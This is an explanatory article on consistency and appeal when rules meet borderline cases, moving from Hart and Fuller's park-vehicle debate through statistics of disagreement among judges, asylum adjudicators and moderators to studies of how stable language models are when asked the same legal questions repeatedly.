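# Consistency and appeal when AI systems apply rules to borderline cases

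## Borderline cases, consistency and appeal: the basic ideas

A borderline case is one where competent people who know the rule and the facts disagree about whether the rule applies. Courts, benefit offices and referees have always had to decide such cases. Language models now decide some too, when they draft arbitration awards, enforce the rules of social media platforms and advise judges. Consistency concerns whether another person with the same case would have got the same answer. Appeal concerns what someone who got a wrong answer can do about it.

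### A car, a bicycle and a truck on a pedestal

In the best-known example in legal philosophy, H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a law that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park. A car plainly breaks this law, but it is unclear whether a bicycle, roller skates, a toy car or an aeroplane does. On Hart's account, a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning, surrounded by a "penumbra" of cases that share some features with the standard instance and lack others. Deduction alone cannot settle a case in the penumbra, because somebody must first decide whether a bicycle, for example, counts as a vehicle. Hart thought that person should acknowledge making a choice and make it in light of the law's purpose.

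The truck example comes from Lon Fuller (1958). In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, he imagined that local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park, and that neighbours who find it ugly invoke the no-vehicles rule. In ordinary speech, the truck is as much a vehicle as the car is. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller used the truck to attack the idea that language alone fixes the core, and had no objection to the penumbra. For Fuller, the car is an easy case only because any purpose one might give the rule, such as quiet or pedestrian safety, would keep a noisy car out.

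Fuller's other example is a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man, waiting at 3 a.m. for a delayed train, sits upright and snores. Another has laid out a blanket and pillow for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. The statute's wording covers only the first man, although its purpose seems to be to stop people from doing what the second did. If Fuller is right, nobody can tell whether a case is borderline from the words of the rule alone.

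People disagree about the park rule. David Turner built an online game around it, and Luu, in *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed*, analysed the answers of 36,902 players, most of them readers of the technology forum Hacker News. The players produced 9,432 different sets of answers, and the most popular set belonged to 11.7% of them. The second and third most popular sets differed only over a broken-down wartime tank in a memorial, a case very close to Fuller's truck. These figures overstate the disagreement on any single question, because two players had to match on every question to count as agreeing. If 90% of players independently gave the majority answer to each of twenty questions, only about 12% would give it to all of them. Still, some 88% of players disagreed on at least one question with the forum commenter who found every answer crystal-clear.

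### Rules, standards and like cases

The people who write a law choose how much of this uncertainty to leave in it. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule fixes the answer in advance. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the example of a 65 mile-per-hour speed limit, which a driver doing 66 has broken. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the answer to someone's judgment after the event. *Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice as a matter of cost. Rules usually cost more to write, because someone has to work out their content beforehand. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people trying to find out what they may do and for whoever judges them afterwards. A body with thousands of similar cases to decide therefore has good reason to bear the cost of writing a rule.

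Most real provisions fall somewhere between rules and standards. "No vehicles" works as a rule for cars but as a standard for bicycles, since nobody knows whether bicycles are banned until an official decides. The park authority could make the wording more precise by changing it to "no motorised vehicle over 50 kilograms". That would clearly allow bicycles, but it would also ban the memorial truck, which perhaps nobody wanted to ban.

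The usual argument for consistency is the maxim "treat like cases alike". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* entry, justice is the opposite of arbitrariness and so requires the same treatment for cases that are alike in the relevant respects. In *Justice and Morality*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, Hart accepted the maxim as central to justice but called it an "empty form" until somebody says which resemblances count, since any two cases are alike in some ways and different in others. A murderer's insanity makes a difference to the charge, for example, but red hair does not. The purpose of the law often determines which resemblances are relevant. If the park rule exists for the sake of quiet, an electric scooter is like a bicycle, but if it exists to protect people on foot, the scooter is more like a moped.

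The legal scholar Peter Westen took this further in *The Empty Idea of Equality* (1982). He argued that once we have the outside values that determine who is like whom and how to treat them, the maxim adds nothing and we should drop it. That seems too strong. Suppose two people commit an offence together for which the law prescribes prison. A judge mistakenly gives one of them probation and sends the other to prison. The second offender can at least complain, and the complaint is about the comparison, since the prison sentence itself is correct. But Westen is right that, in practice, nobody can test for consistency until they have decided which differences ought to matter.

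### Four things called consistency

Judges have begun asking chatbots about contested words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how the American judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". Another judge, Joshua Deahl, used it in an animal-cruelty case to ask whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat harms the dog. Supporters expect this practice to be more consistent than letting judges pick their own dictionaries. Consistency could mean any of four things here, and a decision-maker can have one of them without the others.

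**Repeat consistency** is how often a decision-maker gives the same verdict when asked the identical question again. A language model's answers can vary because it normally picks each word partly at random, and they can vary even when the setting that controls this randomness (the "temperature") is zero. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models grade 15 essay answers from the Thai bar exam three times each at temperature zero. It measured each model's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which also works for numerical marks and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Claude 4.6 Opus scored 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877.

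**Rewording consistency** is how often the verdict stays the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. "Vehicles are forbidden" and "no vehicles allowed" should produce the same ruling on the bicycle. Measuring it properly also requires the repeat figure. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tested 25 models as judges, subtracts the agreement between answers to identical questions from the agreement between answers to reworded ones. Repeat agreement ran from 63% to 100% across its 98 measurements. A model at the bottom of that range contradicts itself so often on identical questions that rewording can hardly lower its agreement further, so a small drop after rewording is not evidence of stability.

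A verdict can change even when the rule's wording stays the same, if the text around the rule changes. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared verdicts on the same scenario when a model saw one rule alone and when it saw that rule within a full set of 57. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always towards leniency. The more lenient verdict could be correct if another rule in the set creates an exception, so a shift isn't necessarily an inconsistency. Exceptions seem unlikely to explain shifts in two thirds of the rules, but we can't rule that out from the percentages alone.

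**The right response to small factual changes** is a different requirement, because the verdict should sometimes change. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, consider a decision-maker competent if its answers change with relevant differences but not with irrelevant ones. In one of their scenarios, a restaurant bans dogs to keep noisy pets from disturbing customers. An unruly dog violates both the text and the purpose of the rule. A blind man's guide dog violates only the text, and a badly behaved pet monkey violates only the purpose. They tested 115 people and four models from 2024 on similar variations of four rules, including the park rule. Text and purpose each influenced the people and all four models, even in scenarios written after the models' training data ended. This is good evidence that the models respond to the same facts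 as people. It does not show how much the verdict should change for the guide dog, which is itself a borderline case.

The last of the four is **agreement between decision-makers**, which statisticians call inter-rater reliability. When the decision-makers are different models, it can be called between-model agreement. In the Thai exam study, agreement among the three models had an alpha between 0.76 and 0.82, lower than any model's agreement with itself. A candidate's mark therefore depended more on which model graded the exam than on which run produced the mark.

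Comparisons between models and people easily confuse variation between individuals with variation in one individual's answers. Nunes and colleagues found that answers from Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o varied about half as much as human answers, with standard deviations of 0.59 and 0.57 against 1.16. But the human figure comes from many different people, while each model figure comes from one model asked many times. One person asked many times might not vary much either. A fair comparison would set a group of people against a group of different models.

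### Consistent and wrong

A warden who fines everyone who enters the park, on foot or otherwise, will always give the same answer to the same question, however it is worded. AI models can come close to this. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked models to sort requirements into those that an automatic checker could verify and those that need judgment, and then asked again in different words. GPT-4o looked nearly stable under paraphrase, but it was putting almost everything in the "judgment" category. When the study wrapped the same questions in neutral template text instead, GPT-4o became the least stable model tested.

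Hart described a judge who lists the features of a standard vehicle, such as that it normally runs on land, can carry a person and propels itself, and then applies the list to every case. The list excludes an electric toy car but may include bicycles and aeroplanes. Lawyers call this formalism, which means deciding by the letter of the legal rule without weighing sympathy or the justice of the result. Hart remarked that with decisions this blind "we might as well toss a penny". A coin has the worst possible repeat consistency and the judge with the list has the best, but in both cases the reasons for having the rule play no part in the result.

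The rule itself can also be at fault. Hart conceded in *Justice and Morality* that officials could justly administer an unjust law, such as one barring people of a certain colour from parks, if they punished only people who had broken it and only after a fair trial. Someone checking only the pattern of verdicts would find nothing wrong.

Researchers distinguish noise, which is unwanted variation in verdicts on the same case, from bias, which is error in one direction. Asking the same question again detects noise but not bias. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) deliberately set correctness aside when it measured stability. In its tests, 12 models judged whole datasets five times with each of three prompts, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.54%. Some small models were more stable than larger ones, but that is no evidence that they judged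 better.

### Putting numbers on disagreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of cases on which two decision-makers agree. Its weakness is that two people who guess will agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

A chance-corrected measure of agreement is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Two raters could agree on 80 of 100 cases when verdicts are split evenly between yes and no, or when yes is the usual answer.

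| | Balanced verdicts | Lopsided verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 40 | 75 |
| Both say no | 40 | 5 |
| Only rater A says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only rater B says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Chance agreement | 0.50 | 0.745 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.22 |

In the balanced column, each rater says yes half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for yes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for no, or 0.50, and kappa is 0.30/0.50. In the lopsided column, each rater says yes to 85 cases, so chance agreement is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745, and kappa is 0.055/0.255. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) gives a similar pair of tables with 85% agreement, where kappa is 0.70 in one and 0.32 in the other. It also includes a table with 90% agreement and a kappa slightly below zero.

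Statisticians call this a paradox, and Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend a different statistic, which stays closer to the raw agreement. But the low kappa does reflect real disagreement about when to say no. In the lopsided column, at least one rater said no in 25 cases, and both did in only 5 of them. If "no" means that a platform deletes someone's account, those 25 cases matter most. It is sensible to report the raw agreement and the split of verdicts alongside kappa. Adding more raters does not remove the problem, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2025) advises checking the figure for each category separately.

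To measure repeat consistency, suppose a decision-maker says yes to a certain case with probability p, independently each time. If two people bring that identical case, the first gets yes and the second no with probability p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so the chance that they get different verdicts is 2p(1 − p). This is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and 0.095 at p = 0.95, so even a decision-maker that says yes 95% of the time treats about one such pair in ten differently. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) uses the chance of agreement, 1 − 2p(1 − p), to compare models trained by the same process on different samples of data. It ranges from 0.5, when yes and no are equally likely, to 1, when the verdict is always the same.

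The p in this formula applies to a single case, and an average over many cases can hide it. If 90 of 100 cases are clear and always get the same verdict, while the other 10 are decided as if by coin toss, two runs will disagree on about 5 cases. Overall agreement is then about 95%, even though the verdict in every borderline case is random.

### Appeal and fair procedure

In an appeal, someone asks a second decision-maker to review a decision and reverse it if it was wrong. In a fresh review, which American lawyers call *de novo* review, the second decision-maker decides the case as if nobody had decided it before. In a deferential review, they consider only whether a reasonable decision-maker, following the right method, could have reached the same result. Many courts decide points of law afresh but defer to the first judge on the facts, because that judge saw the witnesses.

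Review afresh needs a record of the evidence and arguments and a known rule to apply to them, but not the first decision-maker's reasons. Deferential review needs the reasons too, because the reviewer examines them. The reasons must also be a faithful explanation, which means they state the considerations that produced the verdict. Otherwise the reviewer ends up approving an argument that had nothing to do with the decision. Under either system, the person appealing needs the rule and the reasons to know what to dispute.

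Neither kind of review guarantees consistency. Suppose 100 people ride identical bicycles into the park and the warden fines each with probability 0.5, so that about 50 are fined. A deferential reviewer will probably uphold every fine, because a reasonable person could call a bicycle a vehicle. A reviewer who decides afresh and thinks bicycles are vehicles will also uphold the fines, and the other riders will stay unfined because people who win do not appeal. Only a reviewer who decides afresh and thinks bicycles are allowed brings everyone to the same result. If the warden reviews the fines and again decides each case at random with probability 0.5, about 25 of the 50 get their money back by chance. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the reviewer reverses, is then about 50%, but it does not measure the warden's error rate over all 100 riders.

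A coin toss is a fair way to decide who starts a game, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because neither side has a claim to go first. The cyclist, however, has a claim to a decision that follows from the rule and the facts, and fair procedure exists largely to protect such claims. It usually has five elements, though their legal sources differ from country to country. Notice means that people learn the rule and the case against them early enough to respond. A hearing lets them present their own facts and arguments to the decision-maker. An impartial decision-maker has no stake in the outcome and has not already made up their mind. Reasons explain why the losing side lost, in enough detail for it to accept or dispute the result. Review means that someone else with the power to change the decision examines it, and a second run of the same model on the same prompt probably does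 not meet that requirement.

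## How often human judges and moderators disagree about the same case

Human judges often disagree about the same case, so a language model that sometimes contradicts itself is not necessarily less consistent than the people it assists or replaces. Researchers measure human disagreement in two main ways. In a same-file study, they give many decision-makers the same file and compare the answers, as one experiment did with 61 judges and GPT-5. In a random-assignment study, they take real decisions from a court that assigns cases at random and compare the judges' averages.

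A same-file study directly measures how much people differ on one case, because only the judge varies. But the judges know that nobody will go to prison, and they see a file instead of a person. A random-assignment study avoids both problems. Over hundreds of cases, chance should give every judge in a courthouse about the same mix of defendants, so a large and lasting difference in their averages has to come from the judges. But each case has only one judge, so the averages can't show whether two judges would have disagreed about a particular defendant, and disagreements in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

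### Fifty judges and twenty files

In 1974 the federal trial judges of the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, tested how much their sentences would differ for the same defendants. All 43 active judges and seven senior ones took part. Over six weeks they received the same set of about thirty presentence reports, the files that probation officers prepare on convicted defendants, and wrote down the sentence they would impose in each case. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) ranked these sentences from harshest to most lenient. The first twenty reports were real, with the names changed, and the probation chiefs who picked them had instructions to avoid cases that a judge would find unusual.

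Judges given the same extortion case chose sentences ranging from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Twelve judges gave 15 years or more and another twelve gave no more than 8 years and a $20,000 fine, so a few eccentric judges do not explain the range.

The judges also disagreed about whether to send people to prison at all. They were unanimous in only 4 of the 20 cases, each time in favour of prison. One dissenter among nearly fifty judges is enough to break unanimity, but even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, judges still disagreed about prison in 12 of the 20, so most of these ordinary files were borderline on that question. In a postal embezzlement case, four of the nine judges who answered from the Eastern District of New York chose prison and five chose probation, which means that 20 of the 36 possible pairs of those judges disagreed.

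Judges may take less care over a sentence that nobody will serve, and a few of the sentences in the experiment were unlawful. Partridge and Eldridge checked for this by looking only at experienced judges and at eight cases of a familiar kind, where habit should make up for haste, and found about the same spread. They also noted that the experiment might understate disagreement, because every judge read the same probation officer's report, while in real cases different officers describe similar defendants differently.

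A more damaging objection is that in 1974 a parole board decided when most prisoners left. The person with the 20-year sentence could have been eligible for release after 6 years and 8 months. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes a later reanalysis that attributed much of the apparent difference to judges' different assumptions about how long the defendant would really serve. Two judges who wanted the same time in custody could have imposed quite different sentences. This weakens the findings about sentence length, but it doesn't explain why one judge chose prison and another probation.

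### What a 17% gap means

Anderson and colleagues used the random-assignment design to analyse 77,201 federal criminal cases from July 1981 to December 1993. The cases came from 26 court offices where interviews with clerks and the mix of offences before each judge suggested that assignment was random. The researchers counted an acquittal or a dismissal as a sentence of zero, because random assignment covered all cases, including those that didn't end in conviction.

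Their measure is the expected difference between the average sentences of two judges in the same office, as a share of the overall average. If θ<sub>j</sub> and θ<sub>k</sub> are the true average sentences of judges j and k, the gap is

gap = E|θ<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>k</sub>| / E[θ]

Two judges who average 33 and 37 months, for instance, have a gap of 4/35, or about 11%.

The observed averages overstate the gap between judges. Even two judges with identical habits would have different averages after a few dozen cases each, because one would happen to get more serious offenders. For 1986–87, the observed averages imply a gap of about 31%. When Anderson and colleagues used a statistical model to correct for this chance variation, the gap fell to 17%, or 4.9 months.

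Two judges could differ by far more than 17% on the same defendant, because that figure compares their average sentences. Suppose one judge gives 10 months to every thief and 50 to every fraudster, another does the reverse, and they see equal numbers of each. Both average 30 months, so the gap is zero, although they disagree by 40 months about every defendant. The Second Circuit experiment suggests that such cancelling is common. One of its judges gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the most lenient in another, but ranked near the middle on average, so a random-assignment study would probably have found nothing unusual about that judge.

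The judge's identity also explains little of the total variation in sentences, since most of it comes from differences between crimes. In one study that Anderson and colleagues discuss, the judge's identity explained about 2.3% of the variation in 1984–85. They reply that a small share of the variation can still be a large effect for the people concerned, and this seems right. Five extra months matter to a defendant who gets them because of which judge was randomly assigned, even if the difference between sentences for murder and forgery is much larger.

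### What sentencing guidelines changed

Congress responded to findings like those from the Second Circuit with a law that moved sentencing from a standard towards a rule. Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines, which took effect in November 1987, a judge used the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's criminal record to find a sentencing range in a grid of 258 boxes. The maximum in each range was about 25% above the minimum, and judges could leave the range only in limited circumstances.

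The gap between two typical judges fell from 17% in 1986–87 to 11% in 1988–93. It fell less in months, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences were getting longer. It's unclear how much of the drop the guidelines caused. They covered only crimes committed after they took effect, and judges decided about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989 without them. Congress had also created mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, which Anderson and colleagues suspect contributed substantially to the drop. Their most cautious comparison, of the same judges in 1986–87 and 1989–90, shows a drop from about 17% to 13%, which could be due to chance.

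Some of the disagreement may also have moved from judges to prosecutors, who have more influence over the sentence when it follows from the charge. One prosecutor might charge a defendant with a crime that carries at least 10 years, where another would choose a charge leading to 5, and a study of judges doesn't measure that difference. The same law also abolished parole, which had used its own grid to set release dates and may already have been evening out the judges' differences. Differences in time served may therefore have shrunk less than differences in sentences.

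The 11% figure describes a system that no longer exists. The Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines advisory in *United States v. Booker*, after they had been mandatory for almost two decades (Yang, 2014, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*).

### Asylum: 5% before one judge, 88% before another

Judges differ much more in asylum cases, which have a yes-or-no outcome. An applicant must show a well-founded fear of persecution at home for a reason such as religion or political opinion. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) used about 140,000 decisions by American immigration judges from 2000 to 2004. It compared how judges in the same court decided cases from the same country. The courts assigned nearly all cases at random.

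We can learn more from random assignment about asylum decisions than about criminal sentences. If one judge grants asylum to 5 of every 100 people and another to 88, then for at least 83 of every 100 people, the second judge would grant asylum and the first would refuse it. The last column of the table gives this minimum for four pairs of judges, assuming that both judges in each pair saw equally strong cases.

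| Court and applicants | Court average | Low-granting judge | High-granting judge | Minimum share of cases decided differently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 30% | 5% | 88% | 83% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 36% | 9% | 81% | 72% |
| New York, Albanians | 67% | 5% | 96% | 91% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 52% | 3% | 84% | 81% |

Chance differences in the cases each judge received can't explain gaps this large. The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases, enough to estimate each judge's true grant rate to within several percentage points. But these pairs come from the extremes, and a typical pair would disagree less. In New York, only three judges (14%) had grant rates for Albanians more than 50% above or below the court's average, while in Miami half of the judges did for Colombians.

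Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compare one of their starkest ratios, a New York judge 1,820% more likely to grant asylum than a colleague, with the 17% gap in criminal sentences. The comparison is misleading because the 17% is an average over all pairs of judges, while the 1,820% comes from one pair picked for being far apart. The asylum figure also depends on whether one counts grants or denials. Judges probably do differ more in asylum cases than in sentencing, but these two numbers exaggerate how much more.

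Decisions on disability benefits vary in the same way, but less. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite a 1972 article by Robert Dixon on 252 examiners who heard appeals from people refused benefits. Most examiners, 153, reversed 36% to 55% of the refusals, but 19 reversed 66% to 80%, and 26 reversed 21% to 30%.

Judges still differ widely in how often they grant asylum. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from a nonprofit project that collects American court records, covers about six years of decisions up to August 2025. Individual judges' grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These ranges are cruder than the 2007 figures because they mix nationalities and can compare a judge who decided most cases when asylum was easier to get with one who decided most of them later.

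Raw agreement between immigration judges has probably risen since then, because they now grant asylum so rarely. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that judges granted asylum in only 5.5% of the cases they decided in June 2026, down from 38.2% in August 2024. Two judges who each granted 5.5% of the same cases could disagree on at most 11% of them, even if they never granted asylum to the same person. At 38.2%, the limit would be about 76%. The rise in agreement is therefore not evidence that judges now apply the law more accurately.

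### Moderators and annotators

Social media moderators apply a written policy, such as a ban on hate speech, to many short posts, while a sentencing judge weighs a person's whole history. Moderators might agree more often than judges because the policy is narrower, or less often because they work faster and see little context, and the figures for judges don't show which.

A good baseline for moderators would come from a study in which several trained people separately judge the same posts under one policy. Research on crowd annotators, who are usually online workers labeling posts to train or test software, is a poor substitute. Their agreement on hate speech is often low. Some of them disagree about what the policy means, but others may have had little training, worked carelessly, or followed their own idea of what is hateful. If researchers give the annotators no policy, they are measuring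 differences of opinion about hate speech, and a trained team with a rulebook could agree much more often. Platform overturn rates are also a poor substitute, because they cover only appealed decisions.

A platform could compare how many posts each moderator removes, as *Refugee Roulette* did with grants of asylum, but moderators who remove the same number can still disagree about which posts to remove. Suppose two moderators see the same 1,000 posts and each removes 100, but only 60 of these are the same posts. They agree on 92% of all posts, but they disagree about 80 of the 140 posts that at least one of them removed. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, is only about 0.56.

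### Does human disagreement follow a pattern?

*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025), an article about the consistency of language models, accepts that people are inconsistent too. But it argues that human inconsistency tends to follow identifiable patterns, tied to physical and psychological factors, while a model's is random noise. If that were right, human inconsistency would be easier to predict and perhaps to correct.

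Some of the disagreement between judges is predictable from their sex and work history. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that female immigration judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%. Judges who had never worked for the immigration enforcement agencies granted it in 48.2% of cases, compared with 31.3% for those who had worked there for eleven years or more. Among judges with no such experience, women still granted asylum in 59.4% of cases and men in 39.6%, so the larger share of men with long enforcement careers doesn't explain the difference between the sexes.

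The evidence for other likely causes is weaker:

- **Workload.** The size of a judge's caseload made little difference to grant rates in *Refugee Roulette*. A later report, TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, considered whether pressure to decide cases faster was driving immigration judges apart and found no definitive link, although disparities had grown in other administrative courts under similar pressure.
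- **Experience.** Years on the bench had no clear relation to grant rates. In the Second Circuit, the sentences of experienced and newer judges differed significantly in only one of twenty cases, about what chance would produce. With so few judges, though, the test could detect only very large differences.
- **Ideology.** The party of the president whose attorney general appointed an immigration judge had no clear effect. Politics does seem to matter in some other courts. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues cite research on federal appeals judges in which party predicted votes on abortion and capital punishment but not on ordinary criminal appeals.

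These group differences are also small compared with the differences between individuals. The gap between male and female judges is about 17 percentage points, while the two Miami judges were 83 points apart. Knowing a judge's sex and career would help predict the outcome but would leave most of a gap that large unexplained.

Partridge and Eldridge tested whether the judges disagreed because some were harsh and others lenient by temperament. They ranked the fifty judges from harshest to most lenient in each of thirteen cases. Only three judges stayed near one end throughout. Twenty-nine had an average rank within three places of the middle, and 26 of those were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten most lenient in another. The researchers also found no groups of judges who were harsh and lenient in the same cases. They pointed out that every judge might still have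 had a rational and consistent approach, though there would then have to be many such approaches.

Anderson and colleagues found that judges' average severity was fairly stable before the guidelines, with a correlation of about 0.7 between a judge's leaning in one two-year period and the next. This can be true alongside the previous finding, because judges may differ a little in general severity, and keep that difference for years, while differing much more in how they react to particular cases. For example, one judge may be especially hard on tax evaders and another on drug dealers.

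A judge's decisions may also vary from day to day, which neither study measured. No judge in the Second Circuit received the same file twice, so some of the apparent disagreement between judges could be inconsistency within each judge's own decisions. The *National Law Review* article has the same weakness as the comparison by Nunes and colleagues, because both compare differences among many people with differences among runs of a single model. Two different models may well have stable leanings, as two judges do.

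Whether judges differ in consistent ways can matter a great deal to an applicant once a judge is assigned, because a lawyer who knows that the judge refuses 95% of applicants can prepare differently. It hardly matters before then, since the assignment is random either way. A known leaning also lets whoever controls appointments change results. Schuettler (2025), in *Trump Admin Fired NYC Immigration Judges With the Highest Asylum Grant Rates*, reports that the judges the government dismissed on December 1, 2025 had granted asylum 85.5% of the time on average, more than 20 points above the city's earlier average. These figures don't establish why the government chose those judges, but removing them would lower the grant rate even if the remaining judges decided cases as before.

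TRAC found that three quarters of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026 refused a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. Their caseloads and the government's policies also changed, so the increase may not reflect a change in the judges' outlook. Still, a judge's past record is a less reliable guide to future decisions than the stable leanings of the 1980s would suggest.

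### Panels, training and narrower rules

Having several people decide each case can reduce inconsistent verdicts. Suppose 70% of a platform's moderators would remove a post. If two people post the same thing and a different randomly chosen moderator judges each copy, the verdicts will differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If three randomly chosen moderators instead vote separately on each copy and the majority decides, a panel removes the post with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 78.4%, and two panels reach different verdicts about 34% of the time.

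That is a modest improvement for three times the work. Panels reduce disagreement more on easier cases. If 90% of moderators would remove a post, the chance that two verdicts differ falls from 18% with single moderators to about 5% with panels of three. If moderators are evenly split, the chance stays at 50% with a panel of any odd size.

Discussion might do more than voting, since people can persuade each other. In the Eastern District of New York, a judge could not pass sentence without first having the chance to consult two colleagues in a "sentencing council". Supporters hoped that years of consultation would also teach the judges a common approach. The district's ten judges all had at least two years of council experience, but when they answered alone in the 1974 experiment, they still disagreed widely, with sentences in the extortion case running from 5 to 15 years. Partridge and Eldridge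 concluded that councils did little to create a shared approach. They presumed that these judges' sentences were closer together after real consultations, but the experiment didn't test that.

When a panel decides a case, disagreement can also depend on which judges sit on it. Richard Revesz studied challenges to environmental regulations in the federal appeals court in Washington, where three judges hear each case. According to Ramji-Nogales and colleagues, he found that a judge was significantly more likely to vote against a regulation when at least two of the three came from the party expected to oppose it, and that the panel's make-up mattered far more than the judge's own politics. Harry Edwards, a former chief judge of the court, fiercely disputed Revesz's interpretation and argued that law and collegiality explain the results.

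Reviewers disagree on appeal too. In asylum cases from the same group of fifteen countries, one federal appeals court was 1,148% more likely than another to rule for the applicant. Before such a case reaches the courts, it goes to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which used to decide most appeals in panels of three. In 1999 the attorney general, facing a large backlog, allowed single members to uphold some decisions without written analysis. This is faster, but it loses any consistency the panels provided and gives the applicant no new reasons to dispute.

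Narrower rules can also help, and the sentencing guidelines are the best evidence of this. But a rule has to address the cause of the disagreement, which can be hard to find. For each of the last ten files in the Second Circuit experiment, Partridge and Eldridge gave half the judges one version and half another, which differed, for instance, in whether the defendant had pleaded guilty or gone to trial. After a heroin-dealing case, they also asked 43 judges what they would have done if the defendant had been an addict. Fifteen said they would have given the same sentence, five would have reduced it, one would have increased it and twelve would have sent the defendant for observation first. The rest wanted other information, gave an unclear or unlawful answer, or didn't reply. The judges clearly disagreed about addiction, but the researchers concluded that settling this issue, or nearly any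 of the others they tested, would hardly narrow the range of sentences.

Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommend more training for asylum decision-makers, along with stronger and more independent appeals. This is plausible, but their data don't test it. Experience had no visible effect in the Second Circuit, which is mildly discouraging, although judges get little training from years of sentencing if they don't learn how their colleagues would have decided.

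### When disagreement is legitimate

Stephen Legomsky, a specialist in immigration law, argued that we have to live with some inconsistency among judges. The *Stanford Law Review* had asked him to consider what should follow from *Refugee Roulette*, and he cautioned against drastic responses. Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system* describes his answer as controversial.

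There is a good case for accepting some disagreement, because reasonable people who apply a standard will sometimes reach different results. A rule would make the results more uniform, but it would also treat some unlike cases alike, as the weight limit did with the memorial truck. Many judges thought the sentencing guidelines treated unlike cases alike. In a 1996 survey that Anderson and colleagues cite, 73% of federal trial judges said that mandatory guidelines were unnecessary.

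Judges can also agree on the wrong answer. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues say that a judge with an unusual grant rate may be deciding correctly while the rest of the court is wrong. They oppose quotas partly for that reason, and treat an unusual rate only as grounds for a closer look.

The argument for discretion can justify one judge giving 24 months and another 30, since nobody can say exactly how much prison a fraud deserves. It is much harder to justify a 5% chance of asylum in one courtroom and an 88% chance in the next. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues divide the asylum decision into whether the applicant is telling the truth and whether the story, if true, meets the legal test. They expect experienced judges to differ somewhat about truthfulness, which is hard to assess, but relatively little about the law. Neither question is about how generous the country ought to be. If two judges answer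 them so differently for similar applicants, at least one is probably making many mistakes, some of which could send people back to be tortured or killed.

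## Asking a model the same legal question many times

None of the studies of human judges gave a judge the same case file twice. A judge might remember the first answer, but a language model can answer each request with no memory of earlier ones. Researchers can therefore ask a model the same question many times, and two experiments have done so with legal questions.

### Five hundred split appeals

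In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) built 500 questions from decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, which typically hear cases in panels of three. They chose only cases in which one judge had dissented, so judges had disagreed on every question. They left out very short decisions, which are often decided on simple procedural points, and very long ones, which are hard to summarise.

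OpenAI's o1 model condensed each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side. The researchers told it to make both sides equally strong, to give no hint of who had won, and to change the names, because the models they were testing had almost certainly seen the original decisions in training. At the end of each question, they asked the model being tested to think step by step about which party should win, and then followed up by asking for a clear answer.

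Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked each model each question 20 times, at temperature 0 and with every other available setting chosen to reduce randomness. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers were not all the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. They also tested o1, whose temperature is fixed at 1, on 50 of the questions, and it was unstable on 14 (28%, plus or minus 12 percentage points).

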